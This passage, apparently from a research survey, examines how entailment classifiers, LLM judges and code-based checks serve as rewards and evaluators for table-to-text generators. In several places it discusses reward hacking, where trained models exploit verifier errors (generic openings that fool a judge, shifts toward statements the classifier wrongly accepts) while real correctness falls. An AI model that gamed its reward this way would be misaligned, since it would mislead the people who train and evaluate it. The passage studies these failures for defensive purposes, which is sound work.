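Generators do not exploit every clustered error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the errors of a real set of programming tests and found that close to half of the undeserved reward went to incorrect code. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did not affect accuracy on held-out tests, and they did not grow over 800 steps. Other weaknesses are easier for a generator to find. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a language-model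 judge tended to accept answers with a generic opening, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often the classifier errs matters less than whether the generator can find an error and reproduce it. Nearly all of their evidence comes from mathematics and programming. Table descriptions may be more vulnerable to this problem, because the generator chooses which facts to state and can switch to another kind of sentence without failing to answer a question.

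### How often were LogicNLG's judges wrong?

On the LogicNLG pairs of a true sentence and its altered version, Table-BERT was right 65% of the time and the semantic parser 60%. Half of these sentences are true, so accuracy is the average of $a$ and $b$, and the signal $a+b-1$ is twice the accuracy minus 1. That is 0.3 for Table-BERT and 0.2 for the parser, which supplied the reward in the reinforcement-learning experiment.

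A signal of 0.2 can be enough for a model to improve. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which also leaves a signal of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. This result calls for some caution, because a related Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the same test from completely random rewards, and Llama 3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. Still, the parser's accuracy alone doesn't explain why LogicNLG gained so little. The parser's mistakes came from spurious programs and bad entity links, which are unlikely to be spread evenly, and the GPT-2 generators were far weaker than Qwen.

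The human ratings allow a rougher estimate for sentences that a generator wrote. NLI-Acc counted 76.4% of the best model's sentences as entailed, while Chen and colleagues' student raters found slightly more than 20% fully correct. Even if Table-BERT accepted every correct sentence, it must also have accepted enough of the other 80% to reach 76.4%:

$$1-b \;\ge\; \frac{0.764 - 0.20}{0.80} \approx 0.70$$

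If Table-BERT rejected some correct sentences, its false-acceptance rate was higher than 70%. A rate of 70% is consistent with the signal of 0.3 from the altered pairs only if Table-BERT accepted nearly every true sentence. Otherwise, it was worse at judging generated sentences than altered ones. That would be unsurprising, because it was trained on TabFact, where people wrote both the true and the false statements.

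This estimate is rough, partly because the raters saw a sample of only 200 sentences, while the automatic score covers the whole test set. If all 200 came from one model, chance could move the 20% by five or six points either way, and by more if the sample was split among models. The estimate also counts "partially correct" sentences as not entailed. This seems right for a sentence with one false fact, but some of these sentences may have been true and just awkwardly worded. If another 20% of the sentences were in fact entailed, the minimum false-acceptance rate would drop to about 61%.

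Chen and colleagues knew that their automatic evaluators were poor and warned that the scores do not give the true share of entailed sentences. They defended the scores as a way to compare models, because they were stable and followed the same trends as the human ratings. Errors that affect all models equally do not change the ranking. Training on an evaluator's output is riskier, because it pushes the generator toward whatever the evaluator scores highly.

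### What gets through a filter

Filtering has a problem of its own when true sentences are rare. Suppose 20% of a generator's candidates are entailed and $a = b = 65\%$. Out of 1,000 candidates, the classifier accepts 130 of the 200 true ones and 280 of the 800 false ones. The share of accepted sentences that are true is

$$\frac{aP}{aP+(1-b)(1-P)} = \frac{0.13}{0.13+0.28} \approx 32\%$$

The filter improves the training data, but two thirds of it is still false. If the classifier instead accepted 90% of the 200 true sentences and rejected 90% of the 800 false ones, it would keep 180 true and 80 false sentences, so about 69% would be true. For the best LogicNLG model, 20% of sentences were fully correct and Table-BERT accepted 76.4%, so filtering with Table-BERT could not have raised the fully correct share above 26% (20/76.4).

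Reranking selects more aggressively, because it keeps only the highest-scoring sentence. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tried it on summaries of news articles in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*. They used an NLI model to find the highest probability that any one article sentence entailed each summary sentence, then averaged these probabilities to score the summary. Crowd workers had labelled five alternative summaries for each of 200 articles, and 107 of the articles had both correct and incorrect summaries.

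| Ranking by | Incorrect summaries in first place | Wrongly ordered sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original summariser | 42.1% | – |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| People | – | 16.1% |

Two of the five NLI models made the summaries worse. Accuracy on an ordinary NLI dataset did not reliably predict which models would help. The shortcut-stacked encoders were more accurate than InferSent (73.7% versus 70.3%), but of the two, only InferSent reduced the errors. BERT was the most accurate of the three models trained on that dataset and helped most, but the summary it ranked first was still wrong in 28% of cases where a correct alternative existed.

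Falke and colleagues then used ESIM to choose among 100 candidates for each of 100 new articles. Incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. The difference could be chance, but the small improvement from the first test disappeared. Using 100 candidates instead of five may also have hurt, since a larger pool makes it more likely that some false sentence will get an exceptionally high score.

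For example, an article reported that a home built for a former Australian prime minister "has been opened for inspection", but a generated sentence said that the home "was built for inspection". All five NLI models gave the generated sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Falke and colleagues suggest that the models relied on word overlap, a known shortcut in NLI. A table classifier could make the same mistake with "Canada obtained the most medals", because nearly all of that sentence's content comes straight from the table.

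### When a KL penalty fails

One reason to use a KL penalty is that the classifier may be more reliable on text like the generator's original output. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses when the penalty protects against errors in a reward. It writes the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the real quality of an output and $X$ is the error.

The penalty can fail completely if the errors have a heavy tail, which means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. For example, suppose a worthless sentence has a starting probability of one in a million and mistakenly receives a reward of 10,000. If training raises its probability to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 10. The KL divergence is only about $0.001 \times \log 1000$, or 0.007, because the generator behaves as before 99.9% of the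 time. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, some generator can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in real quality.

This particular failure can't happen with an entailment probability, because it can't exceed 1. Writing the worthless sentence one time in a thousand would add at most 0.001 to the average reward. A raw classifier score with no upper limit offers less protection, although Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined.

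However, limiting the reward does not by itself make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues show that quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens, but their result requires errors to be both light-tailed and independent of quality. In their counterexample, the reward is right on average at every level of quality, but has large errors for middling outputs and none for very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, and selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it started.

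Clustered mistakes about sums violate the same condition. In the invented example, a KL weight of 0.2 helped a lot and a weight of 0.01 did not help, but the reward did not distinguish between them. Rad and colleagues likewise recommend the KL penalty for stability, but not as a substitute for a good signal.

### Retraining the classifier

The most direct remedy is to label some of the generator's current sentences and train the classifier on them. This addresses the shift from human statements to generated ones, and it can be repeated as the generator changes. Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to when the classifier needs this retraining. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the generators got stronger. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that many reward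 models get worse on unfamiliar topics, difficulty levels and formats.

The new labels have to be right, which SnowBall assumed without checking. People need to label only a small sample if they sort it by kind of sentence. In the invented example, 200 randomly chosen sentences would include about 20 sums, of which about 16 are false. The classifier would accept all 16, which is obvious when the sums are counted separately but hidden in its overall accuracy of 92%. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell, until corrections based on selective audits reversed the decline.

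Retraining a judge fixes its known weaknesses but can leave others. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, fine-tuning judges on the meaningless tokens that had fooled them cut false acceptances during GRPO from an average of 655 per run to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses. A new search still found tokens that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

If correct verdicts are available but hard to obtain, a trainer can use them at only some steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker at every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the stagnation from near misses, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step.

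A mathematical correction helps much less. Given $a$ and $b$, the adjusted reward $(r-(1-b))/(a+b-1)$ is right on average. With both rates at 65%, an acceptance becomes 2.17 and a rejection −1.17. But this only shifts and rescales the original reward, and GRPO's standardisation removes both changes unless the correction comes afterwards. The correction also uses one pair of rates for all sentences, so it cannot account for the classifier being good at comparisons but very poor at sums.

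### Several classifiers, abstention and early stopping

Requiring several classifiers to agree works well if their errors are independent. If 20% of candidates are true, and each classifier accepts 65% of the true ones and rejects 65% of the false ones, then 32% of the data that one classifier accepts is true. Requiring two classifiers to accept raises this share to 46%, and requiring three raises it to 62%, but all three accept only about 9% of the candidates.

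Real classifiers often learn from the same data and make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that using groups of reward models reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some error patterns. Groups whose members differed from pre-training onwards did better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Averaging removes independent errors, but training then converges on whatever bias remains in the average. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Because a parser and a neural classifier have different weaknesses, they would probably make a better pair than two versions of Table-BERT.

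Abstention means ignoring sentences that the classifier labels with low confidence. For filtering, the ratio of the true-acceptance rate to the false-acceptance rate, $a/(1-b)$, matters more than overall accuracy. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers $a$ from 65% to 40% but raises $b$ to 95%. About 67% of the accepted sentences are then true, nearly the same share as when $a$ and $b$ are both 90%. In reinforcement learning, low-confidence sentences must be left out of the group, because giving them a reward of 0 would count as rejecting them.

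Abstention works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. Falke and colleagues' NLI models wrongly gave a probability close to 1 to the claim that the home "was built for inspection", and the invented classifier gives its highest probability to sums. Abstention would leave both errors in place and might also remove all the difficult kinds of sentences from training.

Early stopping relies on training fixing real errors first, as in the invented table, where it removed false comparisons before it exploited the classifier's mistakes on sums. Stopping at the right moment keeps most of the benefit. The classifier's own score rises throughout, so finding that moment requires correct labels for a sample of sentences from each stage. It can come early. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the checker was accepting nearly everything by step 50, while in Gupta and Joshi's survey,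 a logic checker's scores began to diverge from real performance around step 250.

None of these four remedies is well supported by evidence yet. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Retraining the classifier on correctly labelled output has the clearest advantage for table descriptions, because only this remedy can teach it to judge sums.

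## How can one tell whether the trained generator is more truthful?

In the last section's invented example, the reward rose from 0.62 to 0.95 while the share of true sentences fell from 56% to 23%. A rise in the score used for training is therefore weak evidence that the generator has become more truthful. A score used to choose the KL weight or the stopping point has a milder form of the same problem, because the version that scores best does so partly by chance. A fair test needs a held-out checker, meaning a classifier or judge that was not used for training or selection.

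### A second classifier trained on TabFact

Another TabFact classifier is the obvious choice for evaluating the generator, but it is only partly independent of the classifier used in training. Both learned from the same statements and labels, though their pre-training may differ.

Suppose training turns a tenth of a generator's sentences from true comparisons into false sums. If the second classifier accepts 80% of true comparisons and 20% of false sums, its acceptance rate falls by 6 points, as it should. If, like the first classifier, it has trouble with sums and accepts 80% of the false ones, the rate stays the same. If it accepts 95% of them, the rate rises by 1.5 points, and the results from both classifiers appear to show that the generator has improved.

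### TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc

Researchers working on LogicNLG adopted this kind of check in 2022. *PLoG* (Liu, Dong and colleagues) scored generators by the share of their sentences that TAPAS or TAPEX, trained on TabFact, classified as entailed. These measures, TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc, became standard alongside the older SP-Acc and NLI-Acc.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*, compared all four with human judgments. They cite earlier findings that NLI-Acc and TAPAS-Acc are "overly positive" and that TAPEX-Acc is more reliable. The table gives some of their results on LogicNLG. Its last column shows human judgments of whether the source table entailed each sentence.

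| Generator | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc | TAPAS-Acc | TAPEX-Acc | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, coarse-to-fine | 43.6 | 71.4 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 54 |
| PLoG | 52.8 | 84.2 | 63.8 | 69.6 | 77 |
| LoFT | 53.8 | 86.6 | 67.4 | 61.4 | 81 |
| Llama 2, two examples | 56.0 | 52.4 | 54.6 | 52.4 | 79 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 43.2 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 91.0 | 90 |

NLI-Acc is clearly too high for the first three systems. TAPAS-Acc is below the human figure for the same three, so these results don't show that it accepts too many sentences overall, though it could still accept many false sentences if it rejects even more true ones. GPT-4's SP-Acc is just below that of the coarse-to-fine GPT-2, although people found GPT-4 far more truthful. PLoG's TAPEX-Acc is 17 points higher than Llama 2's, but its human figure is two points lower.

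The study was also an early test of language models as judges of table statements. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two worked examples and had them reason step by step before labelling each sentence as entailed or refuted. They then correlated each measure's average score for each generator with the average human score, leaving out the generators based on GPT-4. The correlation was 0.816 for the GPT-4 judge, 0.804 for TAPEX-Acc, 0.787 for the GPT-3.5 judge and 0.705 for TAPAS-Acc. The GPT-4 judge had the highest correlation although it was less accurate than TAPEX on TabFact. The researchers suspect that the trained classifiers had over-fitted to TabFact's false statements, all of which were made by rewriting true ones.

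These correlations are less reliable than they look, because only eight generators remained. Recalculating them from the study's printed averages for those eight gives about 0.78 for TAPAS-Acc and 0.71 for TAPEX-Acc, whereas the published correlation is higher for TAPEX-Acc. Without the coarse-to-fine GPT-2, by far the weakest of the eight, the correlations drop to about 0.25 and 0.07. On this evidence, the classifiers could recognise one poor system but could hardly rank the others.

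### New tables from Wikipedia

LogicNLG's tables have been public for years, so a language model may have memorised them. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that collects tables from new Wikipedia pages or pages about recent events. From February to May 2025, they gathered a set of 100 English tables with LogicNLG's mix of topics, nearly three quarters of them about sport, and a second set of 200 split evenly among sport, politics, culture and other topics. For comparison, they used older tables from LoTNLG, a version of the LogicNLG test set that Zhao and colleagues had labelled with nine kinds of statement, such as counts, comparisons and superlatives.

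The researchers had six open-weight models write five statements about each table. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3, Gemma 3 27B, Magistral and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers assigned the kind of statement in one set-up and let the model choose it in the other.

For each set, crowd workers then read 1,000 statements from four of the models about 50 tables. They highlighted the words that were wrong and marked each error as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. The classifier scores below are averages for the same four models.

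| Tables | TAPAS-Acc, kind assigned | TAPEX-Acc, kind assigned | TAPEX-Acc, kind chosen | Errors marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 87.2 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 539 |
| New, same topics | 77.7 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 444 |
| New, balanced topics | 76.7 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 480 |

Both classifiers gave the new tables lower scores, but people marked fewer errors on them. With the same mix of topics, TAPEX-Acc fell by less than two points on average, and the drop was not statistically significant for any of the six models. TAPAS-Acc fell by almost ten points when the researchers assigned the kind of statement. Both the classifier scores and the errors people marked indicated that the task was harder on the balanced set than on the sport-heavy new tables.

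The models made fewer errors on the new tables, but that doesn't mean they understood them better. On old tables, they wrote statements such as "3 episodes have ratings above 16%", which requires counting. On new ones, they more often restated a cell, as in "France is in qualifying group D", and so had fewer chances to be wrong. They also made errors that a cell-by-cell check would miss. For example, one model wrote that *Bird* won the most awards of any film at a festival, but the table listed only *Bird*'s own awards.

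TAPAS had a correlation of 0.12 with the human labels, and TAPEX had 0.11. A language-model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.53. These correlations appear to be for individual outputs, which are much harder to compare than averages for whole systems.

A correlation of 0.11 is too low for a useful reward. People found an incorrect or misleading claim in about a third of the statements. If a classifier rejects a fifth of all statements and has a correlation of 0.11 with these human judgments, it rejects about 26% of the bad statements and 17% of the good ones. The signal $a+b-1$ from the last section is then 0.09. At the same rejection rate, a correlation of 0.53 gives a signal of 0.45.

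The comparison somewhat favours Llama, the language model, because it received nearly the same instructions as the crowd workers. Only 54% of the errors the workers marked directly contradicted the table, and TAPEX has no separate category for the misleading or uncheckable ones. Onderková and colleagues also inspected TAPEX's verdicts by hand and found that it did better on simple statements than on complex ones.

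They also found that the usual TAPAS-Acc calculation counts an empty output as correct, while TAPEX-Acc counts it as wrong. On the balanced set, about 10% of the DeepSeek model's outputs were empty when it could choose the kind of statement. Its TAPAS-Acc was 81.5 and its TAPEX-Acc was 80.1. Without the empty outputs, TAPAS accepted about 79% of the sentences and TAPEX about 89%. Counting empty outputs as correct can therefore explain some of the apparent leniency of TAPAS-Acc.

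### Human labels and their errors

Human labels are the usual standard for judging these checkers, but people also make mistakes. In *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, a doctoral thesis from June 2026, Calò had people and language models apply a logic-based classification of hallucinations to texts generated from data and from logical formulas. The human annotators reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the type of data. The language models showed promise as annotators, and using them would make it possible to label far more text.

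One difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. Van Deemter (2024), in *Defining Hallucination*, applied three existing classification schemes to the same texts. If the data describe a cheap Italian restaurant, "x is an Italian restaurant" leaves out the price, which Dušek and Kasner's scheme labels an omission. The other two schemes have no label for it. Reiter (2025), in *defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects that nearly all academic work treats hallucination as yes-or-no, although the cases readers care about are often messier. Readers of a published evaluation often can't tell how its annotators handled such cases. Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed human evaluations of hallucination and found that many left out their guidelines or the level of agreement between annotators.

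When people and language models disagree, the people are not always right. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examined summaries and found that adjudicators sided with the language models in most disputes with the original human labels, especially when the models had given detailed reasons. Persuasive explanations may therefore account for some of these decisions.

Language-model judges also miss some kinds of error, which can favour one generator over another. For *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 110 texts from T5-large, a fine-tuned model, and 110 from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a newer model that they had only prompted. Nemotron's only errors were nine unsupported elaborations, and T5 made three errors of that kind. The two judges, DeepSeek and GLM, caught one of these twelve. Yet on T5's texts overall, they agreed moderately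 to well with the human labels, with kappas of 0.56 and 0.75. Someone who checked the judges only on T5's texts would therefore have had little warning that they were missing nearly all of Nemotron's errors.

### Comparing two generators

To compare a generator trained only with maximum likelihood to one also trained on feedback from an entailment classifier, a researcher should have both write about the same unseen tables. A language model not used in the reward can judge every sentence, and people can label a random sample from each generator without knowing which one wrote what. People must label sentences from both because a judge can be reliable on one generator and poor on the other, as with T5 and Nemotron. The researcher should report empty outputs and refusals separately, so they don't count as true sentences.

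The results also need to be split by kind of statement. In this invented example, training makes the generator slightly worse at both comparisons and sums:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, share of output | 60% | 90% |
| Comparisons that are true | 80% | 78% |
| Sums, share of output | 40% | 10% |
| Sums that are true | 20% | 18% |
| All sentences that are true | 56% | 72% |

The overall figure rises by 16 points only because the generator writes fewer sums. With the original mix of 60% comparisons and 40% sums, the trained generator would score 54%, two points lower than before training. Telling the generator which kind of statement to write, as Onderková and colleagues did in one of their set-ups, prevents most of this shift. Letting the generator choose is still useful as a second test, because it shows what readers would get.

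Researchers can detect other losses only if they also measure fluency, length and coverage. For *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), six experts answered separate yes-or-no questions about texts generated from 100 WebNLG inputs. They found major hallucinations in 40% of the texts from BART and in none from a rule-based system. But they found problems with grammar or readability in 20% of BART's texts and 19% of the rule-based system's, so the two would have scored about the same on fluency alone.

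Coverage is harder to measure well. Eida and colleagues counted the share of a table's rows that at least one statement refers to:

$$\text{row coverage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{N} R_i\right|}{|T|}$$

Here $R_i$ is the set of rows that statement $i$ refers to, and $|T|$ is the number of rows in the table. All four models scored at least 92% on this measure, including Llama 3.1 8B, although only 48.7% of its statements passed the automatic accuracy check. A single statement about "all patients" covers every row, whether or not it is true. Column coverage and the mix of statement types are more informative, and asking people directly about content can also help. For example, the crowd workers who marked errors on the new Wikipedia tables also rated each claim as boring, informative or insightful.

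### How many labelled sentences?

Suppose the true share of entailed sentences rises from 70% to 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number of labelled sentences needed from each generator is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21+0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

That is 2,500 labels in total. With 200 sentences per generator, a typical size for the human evaluations described earlier, the chance of detecting the gain is about one in five. Detecting a larger gain, such as a rise from 50% to 70%, takes far fewer labels, about 90 per generator. Detecting the 0.8-point rise in SP-Acc that LogicNLG's medium model got from reinforcement learning would take about 60,000 sentences per generator, but the test set has 4,305.

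The formula assumes that the labels are correct and the sentences independent. If labellers misjudge 10% of true sentences and 10% of false ones, a five-point gain appears as a four-point gain, and the number of sentences needed rises to about 2,130. Sentences about the same table also tend to be true or false together. With five sentences per table and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the original 1,250 becomes about 1,750, so it is better to label one sentence from each of many tables.

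A good automatic judge can reduce the work. The researcher runs it on a large number of sentences from each generator, then uses the labelled sample to correct its average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's acceptance rate on all sentences} + \text{average of (human label} - \text{verdict) on the sample}$$

Human labels and the judge's verdicts are both 1 for entailed and 0 otherwise. If the verdicts differ from the labels on 10% of sentences, equally often in each direction, about 630 labels per generator are enough. The correction works even if the judge is biased towards one generator, because each generator gets its own correction. But it reduces the number of labels needed only if the verdicts usually match the labels. With a correlation as low as TAPEX had on the Wikipedia tables, the corrected estimate would be noisier than one based on the human labels alone.

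## Can an executed check replace the classifier?

Trained classifiers are unreliable at counts, sums and comparisons, which a computer can calculate exactly. An executed check translates a sentence into a program and runs it on the table, which returns true or false. The Latent Program Algorithm and the parser that supplied LogicNLG's reward both worked this way. Their results were often wrong because the program didn't always mean the same thing as the sentence.

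### One sentence, two programs

The medal table contradicts "Canada obtained the most medals". A correct translation adds up each row and tests whether Canada alone has the highest total:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Add gold, silver and bronze in each row | Canada 6, Mexico 6, Colombia 4 |
| Find the highest total | 6 |
| List the nations with that total | Canada, Mexico |
| Test whether Canada is the only one | false |

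A translator that takes "medals" to mean "gold medals" produces a different program. In the notation of *Logic2Text*, the dataset of logical forms that SnowBall also used, this program is

`eq { hop { argmax { all_rows ; gold } ; nation } ; Canada }`

`argmax` returns the row with the highest value in the gold column, `hop` reads the nation from that row, and `eq` tests whether it is Canada. Each step runs correctly and the result is true, but that result applies only to the sentence "Canada obtained the most gold medals".

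The available functions make such a mistake more likely. *Logic2Text* has a function for adding up a column but none for adding up a row, so a translator limited to its functions has no direct way to write the correct program. Ties are also a problem because `argmax` returns a single row. Mexico and Colombia each won three silver medals, but if `argmax` returns the first of their rows, the check accepts "Mexico won the most silver medals" and rejects the same claim about Colombia.

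A short calculation shows how much the translation matters. Suppose the translator is right for a share $t$ of sentences, and a wrong program returns true with probability $w$, whether or not the sentence is true. The rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection are then

$$a = t + (1-t)\,w, \qquad b = t + (1-t)(1-w)$$

and the signal $a+b-1$ is exactly $t$. On this assumption, LogicNLG's parser, with a signal of 0.2, translated only about one sentence in five correctly.

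In *Improving Logical-Level Natural Language Generation with Topic-Conditioned Data Augmentation*, Liu, Luo and Okazaki (2021) trained GPT-2 to translate the sentences in *Logic2Text* into logical forms. On the test set, 67.0% of its forms matched the human-made form exactly, and 88.7% passed a looser test based on running them on the table. The share of correct translations must lie between these figures, because some forms that didn't match the human ones were still equivalent to them, and some that passed the looser test had the wrong meaning but happened to fit the table. With only 1,000 training examples, the two figures fell to 41.3% and 69.6%.

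### Logic before the sentence

Several systems start with a program instead of translating a finished sentence into one. If the program returns true, a generator then puts it into words. The remaining risk is that the sentence won't express what the program means.

*Logic2Text* contains 10,753 pairs of a sentence and a logical form. Crowd workers wrote sentences about Wikipedia tables, then answered questions about each sentence. For a superlative, they named the column, chose between maximum and minimum, and identified the row. The researchers built the logical form from these answers and kept it only if it returned true. They then turned each form into plain language and asked workers whether it matched the sentence, which removed forms that returned true but had a different meaning.

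Logic2Text trained GPT-2 by maximum likelihood to write a sentence from a table and a logical form. Crowd workers judged 82.4% of its sentences factually correct, compared with 20.2% for the best LogicNLG model, which was not given logical forms. When two graduate students checked a smaller sample against the forms, only 73.0% of the sentences expressed the intended meaning in acceptable English. Fixed templates could express the forms more predictably, but they scored 17.6 BLEU, compared with 31.4 for GPT-2.

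The jump from 20.2% to 82.4% doesn't show how much the logic itself contributed, because a logical form also specifies which facts to mention, and people had written all the forms. Alonso and Agirre (2023), in *Automatic Logical Forms Improve Fidelity in Table-to-Text Generation*, separated these effects. They trained one model to write logical forms from a table and another to turn the forms into sentences. The first model generated many forms, and the system discarded those that returned false and kept the most probable of the rest. On the development set, this step raised the share of forms that exactly matched the human-made ones from 38.9% to 46.5%.

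| Input to the sentence writer | Sentences judged true (%) |
|---|---|
| Table only (figure from *Logic2Text*) | 20.2 |
| Table and selected values | 44.9 |
| Table and automatic logical form | 75.0 |
| Table and human-made logical form | 82.4 |

Selecting the content accounts for about 25 points of the improvement, and the automatic logical form adds another 30. The last gain, from replacing automatic forms with human-made ones, is too small to be certain with 90 sentences per system. The automatic system was also not fully automatic, because it received its selected values from the human-made forms, including the results of calculations, such as an average attendance of 52,500. Without these values, only 4.9% of its forms matched the human-made ones exactly.

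The generator sometimes wrote false sentences even from correct logical forms. For example, in a medal table for the 1961 luge world championships, Austria is the only country with any bronze medals, but the generator wrote that Austria was the only country to win 0 bronze medals. Alonso and Agirre examined a sample of such failures and found that 40% got a comparison wrong or dropped a word such as "roughly" or "most". Another 33% left out part of the logical form, and 27% had faulty wording or misspelled names.

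*PLoG* uses programs only to pretrain the generator. Liu and colleagues started with 35 templates and filled in the blanks by running each program as they built it. With the medal table, they might choose the gold column at random, find that Canada has the highest value and put "Canada" in the last blank, which makes the finished program true. They made about 427,000 such programs from LogicNLG's training tables and trained T5 and BART to produce them. They then trained the models on ordinary LogicNLG sentences by maximum likelihood. The finished generator writes a sentence without producing or checking a program.

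| Model on LogicNLG | TAPEX-Acc, before | TAPEX-Acc, after | Fully correct, before (%) | Fully correct, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 52.4 | 61.7 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| T5-large | 65.5 | 75.9 | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| BART-large | 63.3 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 67.5 |

The human ratings, in the last two columns, confirm the gain for the two larger models but not for T5-base. The TAPEX classifier's scores rose by about ten points for all three, so they would not have shown this difference on their own. BART-large improved the most in the human ratings, although only half of the logical forms it wrote in a separate test were correct. It failed mainly because it misspelled functions and mismatched brackets, so it seems to have learned something useful about tables without learning to write the notation reliably.

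*LoFT* uses logical forms that are true of the table to choose what each sentence should be about. LogicNLG has no logical forms, so Zhao and colleagues used a parser to translate its training sentences into them, which gave 15,637 examples. They trained BART to write each sentence from its table and logical form. For a new table, templates produce a set of true logical forms and BART writes a sentence for each. A classifier trained on TabFact then removes the sentences it labels as false, so LoFT still relies on a learned check.

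Human judges found 75% of the remaining sentences faithful. The lead over R2D2, mentioned earlier, is only about nine sentences out of 250 and could be chance. The gain in variety was clearer, with judges choosing *LoFT*'s sentences as best at covering different parts of the table for 29 of 50 tables, and R2D2's for only five. A true program can be about any part of the table, so this approach doesn't push the generator towards the safest facts, as an entailment reward can.

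These systems used small models by current standards, and none used the result of a program as a reward for the generator.

### Checking finished statements with Python

Newer language models can translate a sentence into ordinary code, which isn't limited to a fixed list of functions. Eida and colleagues tested this in their evaluation STAT-TO-TEXT, which uses statements such as "Most arthritis patients are non-smokers". GPT-5.5 created 100 artificial tables. Four open-weight models wrote 20 statements per table, then each wrote Python code to check its own statements.

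The model saw the column names while writing the code but not the values, so it had to write a general test instead of fitting the code to an answer it already knew. For "most", with $R$ as the set of arthritis patients and $S$ as the set of non-smokers, the correct test is

$$|R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}|R|$$

In the example table, four of the six arthritis patients don't smoke, so the statement is true. The code rejected another generated statement, that most patients over 60 had cholesterol above 200, because only three out of six did.

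| Model | Refers only to table content (%) | True according to code (%) | Tables left | True according to people (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 48.7 | 86 | 56.3 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9 | 71.3 | 94 | 75.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.0 | 87.3 | 78 | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.5 | 93.8 | 95 | 96.5 | 97.5 |

The smallest model never mentioned anything from outside its tables, but fewer than half of its statements passed the check. A test for invented names and values would have missed all of the failed statements.

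People labelled 2,400 statements, covering 30 tables per model, and agreed with the code on 91.2% of them. Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were false rejections and 39 were false acceptances. False rejections were more common mainly because most of the statements were true. The code rejected about 9% of the true statements and accepted about 8% of the false ones. This gives a signal of 0.83, compared with 0.3 for Table-BERT on LogicNLG's altered pairs. In the earlier filtering example, where 20% of the candidates were true, about 74% of those that passed a check with these error rates would be true.

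That comparison favours STAT-TO-TEXT, because its tables were small and tidy. The averages also hide large differences between the models. The published percentages imply that Llama 3.1 8B made 32 of the 39 false acceptances. GPT-OSS-120B made only one, but it had written 21 false statements in the sample, too few for a reliable rate. Because each model checked its own statements, the study can't show how well a strong model would check a weaker one's output.

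Eida and colleagues describe mistakes in the code's logic, not its arithmetic. In one case, the code treated "most" as "all" and rejected a true statement about employees' ratings because one employee was rated 3.8. For the statement that all players were guards, centers or forwards, it marked all 15 players as exceptions, although each played one of those positions. In at least eight cases, it found no exceptions to a statement but still returned false.

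Failed runs are another weakness. GPT-OSS-20B runs failed on 22 of the 100 tables, nine while writing statements and 13 while checking them. Llama 3.1 8B runs failed on 14, all while checking. The accuracy figures exclude these tables, so they are too high if the excluded tables were harder than average. If the check were used as a reward, a failed run would have to count as no verdict, because a reward of 0 would penalise statements that are merely hard to write a program for. Eida and colleagues used the check only for evaluation, not to train a generator.

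### Rewards for cells and calculations

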